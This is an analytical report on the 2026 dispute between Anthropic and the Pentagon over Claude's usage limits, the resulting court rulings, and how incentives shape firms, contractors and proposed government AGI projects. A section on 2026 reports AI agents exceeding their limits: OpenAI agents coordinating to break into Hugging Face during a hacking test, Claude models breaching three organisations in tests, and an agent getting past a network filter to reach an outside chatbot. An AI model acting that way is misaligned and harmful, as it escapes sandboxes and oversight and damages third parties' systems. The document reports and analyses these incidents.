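American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months, and in July 2025 the department's central AI office signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for defence customers allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it had always prohibited the two uses that later caused the dispute. These prohibitions were purely contractual, as Anthropic could not see the department's prompts and had no technical means of enforcing the policy.

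In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped all but two. In his January 2026 strategy, Hegseth then made "any lawful use" a required term in the Pentagon's AI contracts.

On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies, to make the company provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

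The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon and some other agencies had six months to phase it out. Hegseth then issued an order to designate the company. He also said that no business working with the US military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have stopped a company that sold boots to the Army from using Claude to write advertisements.

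### Who should decide

The Pentagon's argument begins with democratic control of the armed forces. Officers answer to an elected president and to Congress, which writes the laws. A company does not, so it should not be able to forbid something the law allows, just as a missile's manufacturer does not choose its targets. Restrictions can also cause trouble in a crisis, because a commander under attack may not have time to ask for an exception. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, told the court that in a December 2025 meeting Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call them in real time to get one. The Pentagon objected to letting the supplier decide, though NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* notes that the department has said it does not intend to use Claude for either prohibited purpose.

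Anthropic also accepted that the military makes military decisions. It argued that it knew how its own models fail, and that they were not reliable enough to select and kill people without human control. On surveillance, it objected that the law had not caught up with AI. An agency might lawfully obtain records of a person's purchases, movements and social contacts from separate sources, but until recently it had too few analysts to combine them for millions of people. Amodei said that the exceptions "relate to high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making", according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. A seller can normally decline a sale, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

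Both arguments have a weakness. The Pentagon's standard of "any lawful use" offers little protection where the law is out of date, and the Pentagon's own lawyers interpret the law. But if every supplier added its own exceptions, the military would have to plan around many sets of rules written by people nobody elected, and another company's rules might be much less sensible than Anthropic's two.

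### Two designations and two rulings

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two statutes. Section 3252 of Title 10 covers the Pentagon's purchases for national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or commanding forces. Section 4713 of Title 41, part of a 2018 law on federal purchasing, defines risk more broadly.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
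| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Similar acts, or "otherwise manipulate" the product |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful, 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |

Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco issued a preliminary injunction against the section 3252 designation and the two directives of 27 February. She delayed its effect for seven days so that the government could appeal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026). In April the Washington court refused to suspend the other designation. It considered financial harm to one company less important than the danger of judges managing the military's AI supply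 during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

In August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had retaliated against the company's speech, denied it a hearing and exceeded its authority under section 3252. She rejected one claim, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, according to Mondaq. The Pentagon had at first argued that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of an operation. It later dropped this argument, because the company cannot access a model once the department has installed it. The government also conceded that the technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic to leave future models intact. Lin thought that criticism in the press was not evidence of planned sabotage.

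Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the Washington court's September opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined him. They read "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On that reading, the statute can apply even if Anthropic wishes the military no harm. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a later model would refuse something the department needed. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, apparently because she thought Anthropic fell outside the statute's definition.

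The two rulings can both stand because they apply different definitions and neither court reviews the other's decisions. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the Washington majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, but held that section 4713 did not require a "bad motive". After September, the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work. Other agencies could still buy it, and contractors could still use it in their other work.

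The rulings are harder to reconcile on retaliation, which Lin found and the Washington majority did not. The government can win a retaliation case by showing that it would have acted the same way without the speech. That is easier to show for a decision to keep Claude out of defence work than for a ban covering every agency and every contractor's private business. But this explains only part of the difference, because Lin also found retaliation in the section 3252 designation, which also mainly kept Claude out of defence purchases.

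On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The worry is reasonable, because all the large AI developers train their models to refuse some requests. The majority seems to answer that the secretary still has to judge whether the risk is serious, and that courts should mostly defer to him. On 18 November the government opposed a rehearing, as Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three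 major cases since 2018, though three cases are not many to predict from.

### Command, autonomy or punishment

The Pentagon's interest in protecting lawful command explains its original demand well. The department asked for "all lawful uses" months before the dispute became public, and Hegseth then applied the rule to every supplier. That interest would also justify ending the contract, and Lin agreed that the Pentagon could choose its own AI vendor. But it does not explain why the department used a severe and rarely invoked law instead of ordinary procurement channels, a choice that Notice & Comment, a law journal's blog, pointed out in May. It explains even less why Hegseth tried to control what contractors did in their private business, which the government later conceded he had no authority to do.

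The department might instead have been protecting its institutional autonomy. Hegseth told Amodei that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. Until then, Claude had been the only AI platform allowed on the Pentagon's classified network, so the department was giving up something valuable to keep control, much as the FBI did in Wilson's account when it avoided drug enforcement. But an institutional interest should last, and the department had accepted the restrictions for about two years. While they were in force, its security staff cleared Anthropic and its AI office signed the July 2025 agreement. The department's position changed under its current political leaders. If a later secretary allowed suppliers to set limits and the contracting offices still refused to accept those limits, the case for an institutional interest would be much stronger.

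The court record does contain one sign of a narrower interest. The department's rules require its under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk before a section 3252 designation, but the only analysis behind this one was a four-page memo by Michael. He was judging a company he had negotiated with, and his directorate includes the office that runs GenAI.mil. The department may have relied on his memo out of haste more than any plan to bypass the intelligence staff, because it produced nearly all the supporting documents within two days.

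The strongest evidence that the measures were retaliation is their breadth and the reasons officials gave for them. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", and Hegseth accused it of "arrogance". Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract and said "I think we are very close here", an odd message to send to a company suspected of sabotage. The threat to use the Defense Production Act was also odd, because it would have forced the Pentagon to rely on a supplier it claimed to distrust.

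The punishment came one day after Amodei's public refusal, but Hegseth had set a deadline for that day before Amodei made his statement, which weakens the timing as evidence of retaliation. The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused privately, and that officials who wanted to punish speech would have stopped negotiating. Lin replied that officials could have wanted both a public punishment and a private deal. She also noted that the record did not mention a supply chain risk until after the press had reported on the talks.

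The Pentagon still relied on Claude in the Iran war after the talks had failed, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which cites CNBC. This suggests that commanders did not expect sabotage, but they may just have had no other model ready on classified systems.

The contract term therefore seems best explained by lawful command, and the attempt to cut Anthropic off from other customers by retaliation. A rival explanation probably does fit better, which was this report's fourth question, because political leaders ordered the most damaging measures themselves. The section 4713 designation is the hardest to classify because two appeals judges found ample support for it, but it came from the same officials in the same week as the other measures.

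Michael was still defending the designation on CNBC on 20 November. He said that Anthropic's terms prohibited battlefield management and weapons development, a claim that goes well beyond the two restrictions in the court record. He may have meant the company's commercial policy, which is stricter than the one for defence customers and could affect contractors who use the ordinary version of Claude.

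### What Anthropic stood to gain

Anthropic has interests too, so its account of its motives deserves the same suspicion as the Pentagon's. The best evidence that it acted on principle is that it refused even after Hegseth told its representatives on 24 February that he would cut the company off from the department and its partners. But the principle was fairly narrow, because Anthropic had already agreed to a wide range of military work. Its objection to autonomous weapons also rested largely on Claude's present reliability. We will learn more about how seriously it meant that argument if it still refuses after tests show that a model is reliable enough, or if it drops the restriction before such tests exist.

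The refusal probably helped Anthropic's reputation with some people. The company presents itself as unusually careful about AI safety, and publicly abandoning the restrictions would have undermined that claim. Amodei had published a long essay on the dangers of AI surveillance in January and discussed the subject with the New York Times in February, during the talks. Michael accused the company of using the negotiations for public relations. An internal memo attributed to Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's own Pentagon deal as "safety theater", which was both a policy criticism and an attack on a competitor. But more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic after the designation to express fear or doubt, so any gain in reputation was uneven.

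Recruitment is a plausible motive for Anthropic's position, but there is no good public evidence for it. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, which suggests that some of the people it might want to hire cared about the dispute. Evidence that more such people then applied for jobs at Anthropic, or that its managers had expected them to, would support this explanation.

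Anthropic's refusal put its short-term revenue at risk. The agreement was worth at most about $100 million a year, but Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". That estimate may be high, because it helped Anthropic's case. The dispute did not ruin the company, which listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian report. Investors may have admired the refusal, ignored it or bought the shares despite it. Nor does the lost revenue prove that Anthropic acted on principle, since a company can give up revenue now in the hope that a reputation for caution will bring in more later.

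### The other suppliers

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Oracle, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services for classified work. The Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon’s push to become an ‘AI-first fighting force’* (2026) reports that the companies had agreed to "lawful operational use". Google had left Project Maven eight years earlier because of protests by its employees.

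Michael said the department had learned that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". Using several suppliers is sensible whatever one thinks of the dispute, since a single supplier can go bankrupt, raise its prices or fall behind. But it also weakens each supplier's ability to insist on conditions. Suppose two companies would both prefer to prohibit autonomous weapons, but each would rather sign without the prohibition than lose the contract to the other. The Pentagon can tell each company that its rival is ready to sign, and both will drop the condition. If both refused, the department might have to accept the prohibition or go without a model, but competition law could make it risky for the companies to agree in advance to refuse.

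The agreements are therefore weak evidence that the eight companies think unrestricted use is safe. Some may believe that elected governments should decide, and others may have shared Anthropic's doubts but signed after seeing what happened to it. Some could also have kept limits in another form. OpenAI reportedly agreed a "safety layer" with the Pentagon, which is the arrangement that Amodei's memo attacked. A model that refuses a task also restricts its user, whatever the contract permits. The published summaries are too short to show how much the terms differ.

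The Pentagon's pressure on Anthropic went beyond ordinary buying power. The Pentagon is the main customer for an American warship, but AI companies have millions of other users and can survive without its business. Hegseth's threat was so serious because it also reached sales to those other users. Even if "multiple billions" meant only two billion, Anthropic stood to lose about twenty times what the agreement could bring in each year. A private customer that disliked a supplier's terms could not order thousands of other companies to take their business elsewhere.

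This could also leave the Pentagon less well informed. Hegseth told Amodei that the other vendors had never raised such concerns, apparently as a point in their favour. A supplier that discovers its model confuses surrendering soldiers with armed ones may hesitate to tell the department, given how it treated the last company that publicly said its product was not ready.

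## How firms in competitive markets differ

Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms partly because it had other customers, whereas a government laboratory that refused an order would have no other source of funding. But firms also employ managers who want larger teams, defend old projects and tell their superiors what they want to hear. An institutional interest can therefore develop in a firm as easily as in a ministry. The main difference is what customers, investors and regulators can do about it.

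### What ends a failing project

In the 1970s the Hungarian economist János Kornai noticed that state-owned firms in his country seldom closed, however much money they lost. The government gave them subsidies, tax relief or easy loans, and their managers learned to expect this help. Kornai called this a "soft budget constraint". *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint* (Kornai, Maskin and Roland, 2003) extends the idea to market economies, where banks and governments also rescue failing organisations.

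Even an honest and competent funder can end up in this position. Suppose a ministry spends 10 million on software to predict when trucks will break down. The software works badly, but another 5 million would make it worth 8 million. Nobody would have approved a project that cost 15 million and was worth 8, but once the first 10 million is gone, it makes sense to pay 5 million for something worth 8. A manager who foresees this can propose weak projects with some confidence, because the ministry will find it worthwhile to finish them. Investors in a start-up face the same choice, but there may be too many of them to agree on a second payment, or they may have run out of money.

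A funder that cannot stop projects later has reason to screen them carefully before they start. Qian and Xu (1998), in *Innovation and Bureaucracy Under Soft and Hard Budget Constraints*, show that bureaucratic screening can be the best available substitute for a hard budget, although it rejects promising projects and delays innovation. Slow approval and reluctance to cancel, two common complaints about military programmes, may therefore have the same cause. Both are especially harmful in AI, because it is hard to know in advance which methods will work.

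The leading AI firms may not have hard budgets either. In September 2025 The Information reported that OpenAI expected to burn through about $115 billion by the end of 2029. A year later, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the company was seeking at least $30 billion more at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Google and Meta can pay for AI with advertising profits. A company that can raise money however much it loses may keep a bad project going for as long as a ministry would.

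This objection is largely right about the firms as a whole, at least for now. But investors who fund losses because they expect later profits can change their minds, and they have no duty to rescue the company. The managers Kornai described expected a rescue even when nobody expected a profit. Something closer to such a rescue came up in November 2025, when OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government might guarantee some of the company's borrowing for chips. She soon withdrew the remark, and David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said there would be no federal bailout because other companies would replace one that failed. His claim is believable while there are several good suppliers, but much less so if the armed forces come to depend on one.

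Competition also works faster on products than on companies. A business that dislikes a model can often switch to a rival's in a few days, and the developer will lose revenue. But if soldiers dislike the software their service has ordered them to use, its supplier may lose nothing until the contract ends.

### What gets rewarded

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991) explain in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* why paying for results can make an organisation worse. They give the example of teachers whose pay depends on their pupils' test scores. The teachers may work harder, but they will spend less time on curiosity or clear writing, which the tests do not measure. In their model, a fixed wage can be better than a bonus even when the employer has a good measure of one task, because the bonus draws attention away from the others.

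Suppose a team divides its week between releasing AI software and looking for dangerous faults in it. The value of its work is ten times the square root of the product of the hours spent on each task, so each task is worth little without the other. On a fixed wage, the team works 40 hours and splits them equally, as its manager asks. The manager then offers a bonus for each release.

| | Hours on releases | Hours on faults | Total hours | Value of the work |
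|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 20 | 20 | 40 | 200 |
| Bonus for releases | 45 | 5 | 50 | 150 |

The team now works a quarter more and spends more than twice as long on releases, but its work is worth a quarter less. Going by the figures, the manager would see a great success. With a larger bonus, the team might stop looking for faults altogether.

Niskanen thought that agencies had too little reason to control their costs, but on this theory weak incentives are sometimes deliberate and sensible. An agency whose main task is hard to measure might do worse if it rewarded measurable results, as a sales department does. Hegseth's instruction to consider the number of users when deciding an AI system's funding carries this risk. *Haste Makes Waste* describes a similar mistake in China, where central and local governments set targets for the number of patents and paid large subsidies to reach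 them, although many trivial patents may be worth less than one good one.

Firms have the same trouble with their own staff, but they can also measure their overall performance by whether customers pay more than the product costs. Profit measures usefulness better than the number of accounts does, but it leaves out harm to people who are not customers, and it may be of little use for judging a firm that is years from making a profit.

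Holmström and Milgrom propose putting tasks that are easy to measure in one job and tasks that are hard to measure in another. Workers in the first job can then have a strong bonus, and those in the second a fixed wage. This is a good argument for separating testers from the people who deploy AI, in companies as well as in the Pentagon. The separation works only if those who deploy the software cannot ignore the testers or deny them resources.

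### Who pays for a fault

In *The Proper Scope of Government*, Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) ask when a government should do a job itself and when it should pay a company to do it. They assume that no contract can cover everything that matters, so the owner of a facility decides what to do about anything the contract leaves out.

Suppose the manager of a test range for military AI could save 10 million by dropping some tests, which would leave faults that cost the public 8 million. Finding the saving would take effort that he counts as a 4 million cost, so society would lose 2 million overall. But if he owns the range and the contract does not require those tests, he keeps the whole 10 million and comes out 6 million ahead.

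If he is a government employee, he needs approval to drop the tests. The government cares about the faults, so the change is worth only 2 million to it. Suppose it could carry out 60 per cent of his idea without him. He can then bargain over the other 40 per cent, or 0.8 million, and if they split it equally he gets 0.4 million, which isn't worth his trouble.

With the same numbers, private ownership works better when the manager has an idea for improving the tests. Suppose the improvement would be worth 10 million more than it costs to run, and developing it would again take him 4 million of work. As an owner he could sell it to the government for half its value, or 5 million, so he would develop it. As an employee he would get only 2 million, so he wouldn't. Private owners therefore have stronger reasons both to improve quality and to cut costs, but they may cut costs too far.

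Hart and colleagues conclude that private companies should usually make weapons, because new designs are very valuable and a contract can specify how a weapon must perform. They think armed forces should stay public. A government can dismiss a general it suspects of treason, but it might be unable to act against a private army until the army broke its contract, which could be too late. Military AI falls between these cases, because a contract can specify how often a program must recognise a tank in snow but not every situation in which it should hold fire.

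Their model has one customer and one supplier, so it fits a contractor better than a company that sells chatbots to the public. They expect competition to help when customers can judge quality, as parents may be able to judge a school. It helps less in hospitals, where patients often cannot tell whether they got poor care. Customers can judge whether an AI system writes good code, but they may not know whether it would break into a stranger's server.

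Nuclear power is an encouraging case for private incentives. From the late 1990s, American utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to companies that relied on competitive electricity markets for their revenue. The other reactors stayed under price regulation, which largely covered their owners' costs. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) compares the two groups before and after the sales and finds that safety improved at the reactors that were sold. They had fewer fires, unplanned power changes and serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. Because such events are rare, the size of the improvement is uncertain, but the estimates give no sign that safety got worse.

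In a separate study that Hausman cites, Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found that the reactors also generated more electricity under their new owners. Generation rose by 10 percentage points, or more than 40 billion kilowatt hours a year. A reactor is cheap to run once it is built, so its owner loses a lot of money each day it is out of service. This gave the new owners a financial reason to maintain the reactors carefully.

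This comparison is mostly between private companies under different pricing rules, so it reveals little about state ownership. Benson (2019), in *Unbundling the Atom*, mentions a study of Indian states that moved their coal plants into separate companies with more autonomy. Unplanned outages fell by 25 per cent, although the states still owned the plants. Governments may therefore be able to improve incentives without privatising.

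The nuclear result applies only partly to AI. Hausman stresses that it depended on a strict regulator that could close an unsafe plant, and no American agency licenses advanced AI models as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors. She also could not measure the risk of a catastrophe, for which the owners' liability was limited. A fault that takes a chatbot offline costs its developer money immediately, so competition should reduce such faults. If a model helps someone make a weapon, its developer may lose no money until the harm is done, and may then lose far less than everyone else.

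### Who can inspect

When the American government regulates a private power plant, it can fine the owner and ultimately close the plant. Doing this to another part of government is much harder. Konisky and Teodoro (2015), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, point out that the Environmental Protection Agency could hardly put the US Navy out of business. Fining a public agency also takes money from the public that the regulator is supposed to serve.

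They argue that public bodies find it harder than companies to comply with regulations, and easier to break them. A company can often raise its prices to pay for a filter, but a town has to persuade voters or councillors to fund one. A public body is also more likely to have allies in the legislature who can exempt it. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost several legal fights over the effect of its Tellico Dam on an endangered fish, but Congress then let it finish the dam.

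To test this, Konisky and Teodoro compared public and private power plants and hospitals under the Clean Air Act, and public and private water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act. According to Teodoro and Konisky's (2015) summary, public power plants and hospitals were about 20 per cent more likely than similar private ones to commit a high-priority violation, and public water utilities were about 14 per cent more likely to commit a health violation. Regulators were about 20 per cent less likely to fine a public power plant or hospital that broke the rules than a private one. Differences in other penalties were only a few per cent.

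Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015) reports that Konisky cautioned against simplistic conclusions. Towns did not choose at random whether to own their water supply, and public utilities may serve the places that private companies avoid. The gaps are probably not the same size in AI, but they might run in the same direction. A military programme can cite national security as well as public service when it asks for an exemption, and the Pentagon has a board that can waive the department's non-statutory rules.

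But governments have inspectors that companies lack. The Government Accountability Office could ask ten parts of the Pentagon who was watching their AI systems, and it published the answers. Nobody has a similar right to question ten AI companies. In some industries, companies inspect each other. American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, and Wolak and Taylor cite its thorough monitoring as one reason for the industry's relative success in managing risk. Each operator knew that an accident at another's reactor could close its own. AI companies may have less reason to inspect each other if a rival's accident would bring them its customers.

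### Haste and restraint in 2026

A firm that delays a product may lose sales to a rival that does not. Bostrom (2025) notes in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that if one AI company declines to develop something harmful but profitable, another may develop it instead. Even a careful company can therefore argue for going ahead, since holding back would cost it money without making anyone safer.

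In February 2026, Anthropic loosened its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would pause only if it also had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Competition clearly encouraged the change, since the new condition is about competitors. The policy took effect on 24 February, the day Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum. That same week, the company refused a customer's demand to drop two other restrictions.

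The case for the new policy is reasonable, since a pause by one company might leave a less careful competitor with the most capable model. But in a close race no company is far ahead, so every company can make this argument.

The events of the summer showed how the companies would respond when something went wrong. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reports that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations in badly configured tests going back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic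 says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026), and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic also stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks, although its new policy did not require it to. By early September both companies were releasing models again. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and OpenAI began to roll out GPT-6 Astra two days later.

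On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got past a network filter and consulted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) describes a much broader pause that followed. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed government websites. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

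Competition for the best model should have discouraged all these delays. Anthropic had launched a strong new model, Claude Opus 5.5, on 22 September, so waiting put OpenAI at a disadvantage. But competition for customers may have encouraged delay. A bank does not want an agent that might access someone else's computers without permission, and a public failure could have harmed OpenAI more than a late release. OpenAI was also facing a Senate investigation. Or it may simply have been worried about the model. The delays lasted weeks or months, and it is much less clear whether either company would accept a delay of two years.

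Several company leaders seem to have wanted help with this problem. In September Amodei called for AI companies to coordinate their pace and let outside evaluators work inside them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, according to ANI, an Indian news agency. Such evaluators could do some of the nuclear institute's work if the companies let them publish bad news.

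Commercial pressure gave the companies mixed reasons to disclose the breaches. OpenAI had little choice about disclosing the largest one, because Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. Anthropic's disclosure looks more voluntary. It came two weeks after Hugging Face's announcement, when an admission would do less damage to Anthropic's reputation relative to its main rival's. Customers and courts could also punish either firm severely for hiding a breach that later came out.

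A classified programme would probably not have made these disclosures publicly. In 2010 security researchers found Stuxnet, a program that had damaged Iranian centrifuges and then spread to computers in other countries. Journalists traced it to the United States and Israel, but neither government has formally admitted responsibility. The National Security Agency was somewhat more open after it lost control of EternalBlue, a hacking tool that exploited a flaw in Windows. It did not tell the public, but it reportedly warned Microsoft, which released a fix in March 2017, two months before criminals used the tool in the WannaCry attack.

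A classified programme could have told congressional committees about the break-in without showing other attackers how it worked, and it could have paused without frightening investors. But if it had decided not to pause, few outsiders would have known there was anything to object to. Hugging Face would still have noticed the attack, but it might never have learned who was responsible.

### Contractors and their investors

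Defence contractors have private owners but one dominant customer, so they share some of the incentives of a competitive firm and some of those of a state agency. In 2022 the Pentagon counted five main aerospace and defence contractors, down from 51 in the 1990s, after a long series of mergers that its own officials had at first encouraged. It now depends on these five and cannot easily let one fail, so they face less pressure to stay within their budgets than most private companies do.

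Under a traditional cost-plus contract, the government pays a contractor's allowable costs plus a fee. If the contractor finds a cheaper way to do the work, most of the saving goes to the government, and the lower cost may also reduce the fee on the next contract. Because the government pays for testing, the contractor has little reason to skip tests, which protects quality to some extent, but it has even less reason to finish early.

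Newer companies such as Anduril usually develop products with their investors' money and then try to sell them to the Pentagon. If a product doesn't sell, the investors lose money. This is a stricter budget constraint than most contractors have faced, and it should stop bad projects sooner. Venture capital funds have put large sums into companies that work this way. In June 2025 Anduril raised $2.5 billion at a valuation of $30.5 billion, in a round led by Peter Thiel's Founders Fund, which also backed Palantir.

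Investors gain if military demand grows, whether or not the country needs more weapons. A fund that owns shares in several drone companies would benefit from a larger drone budget even if those companies win only part of it. The fund therefore has good reason to pay for reports on the Chinese threat and to support politicians who take that threat seriously. The threat may well be real, and people who believe in it are more likely to invest in weapons. But a fund also needs to sell its shares at some point, perhaps years before a war shows whether the weapons work.

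AI companies with many civilian customers depend less on military demand. Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at such companies and found that they generally considered the Pentagon an attractive customer despite its contracting rules. These companies could leave if the terms became too bad, which a company that makes only military drones cannot do. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic made leaving more expensive by threatening its civilian sales as well.

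Contractors are also less liable for faulty products than ordinary manufacturers are. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court protected suppliers of military equipment from many lawsuits over the equipment's design. A supplier has this protection if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier had warned the government about any dangers that only the supplier knew of. The last condition gives contractors a reason to be honest with the Pentagon. That condition is harder to apply to an AI model whose developer does not fully understand it, because both the developer and the government may be unaware of its dangers.

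## A government project to build AGI, and the Manhattan Project as precedent

Customers, investors and regulators can each restrain an AI company, but none does so reliably. Some people therefore want the US government to take charge of developing AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work). Their usual model is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945. The government kept the project's bomb laboratory and later added a second, so we know a good deal about how such an organisation behaves after finishing its original job.

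### Who would own it and who could stop it

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that some form of government AGI project would exist by 2027 or 2028. In *IV. The Project*, part of his *Situational Awareness*, he expects the leading laboratories to merge more or less voluntarily and work with the Pentagon much as Boeing does. The state would direct the programme, and a few hundred company researchers would move to a secure site. He doubts any start-up could keep Chinese spies out and thinks competition could push companies to rush past safety problems. He also does not want a chief executive to command something comparable to a nuclear arsenal.

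Aschenbrenner trusts the government's courts, laws and military chain of command because they have lasted for hundreds of years. He says AI companies' special governance structures collapsed at their first test. But he admits he is not confident that a government project would be competent, and he calls this perhaps the most important open question. His argument from tradition also covers only part of the problem, because generals who would refuse an illegal order may still exaggerate their programme's progress to the president.

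In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) asks how to make a centralised project safer, without taking a position on whether to centralise. She expects the project's incentives to favour people who are less cautious about the risks. Under her plan, any member of the technical staff could stop a training run, though longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. Before each major step, such as training a model or connecting it to new systems, the developers would have to convince a civilian board of technical experts that the step was safe. Congress would make the board's decisions binding. One separate team would estimate the risk of catastrophe, and another would audit the developers.

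She accepts that nobody may yet be able to make such a case for a very advanced model, so the project would probably have to pause. The board might then have to keep refusing an organisation that had spent enormous sums, while officials warned that China was catching up. Members whose careers did not depend on the project would find this easier, and she suggests recruiting some of them from independent groups such as METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face attack.

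Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a project that relies on governments to check each other. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Nine democracies would found the project and contract the development to one or more companies. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes and could decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as whether to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The other eight founders would hold 15 per cent of the votes between them, but any four of them could block a major decision.

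The leaders of the founding countries would also have kill switches for the project's data centres, half of which would be in the United States. The switches are meant to stop the Americans from seizing everything once AGI exists, but an ally would have to be willing to shut down American computers in a crisis, and engineers at a data centre might find a way to remove its switch. The plan's author accepts that an international project would be more bureaucratic than a national one.

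Bostrom would rather leave AGI with companies and let people around the world buy shares in them. The host government would regulate the companies but promise not to nationalise them. He points out that a purely American project would exclude 95.8 per cent of the world's population from ownership. He relies on investors, including foreign governments and influential Americans, to defend their property. In the preamble to a later version, Bostrom calls the model "basically the status quo" and says he does not hold it with very high conviction.

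The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic weakens his argument, because it showed that the government can badly hurt a company without taking its property. But a company can challenge the government in court, whereas a government laboratory could hardly sue the president over bad orders.

### Would one project end the race?

A single project would have no Western competitor, which is one of the main attractions of centralising. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examine this idea in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). Their argument has four premises:

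1. One project would reduce racing between Western developers, though perhaps not by much.
2. It could either ease or intensify the race with China.
3. It would concentrate power.
4. It could make the models harder to steal, but would also give thieves more reason to try.

They conclude that centralising is probably harmful overall, because the danger from concentrated power is clearer than any of the benefits.

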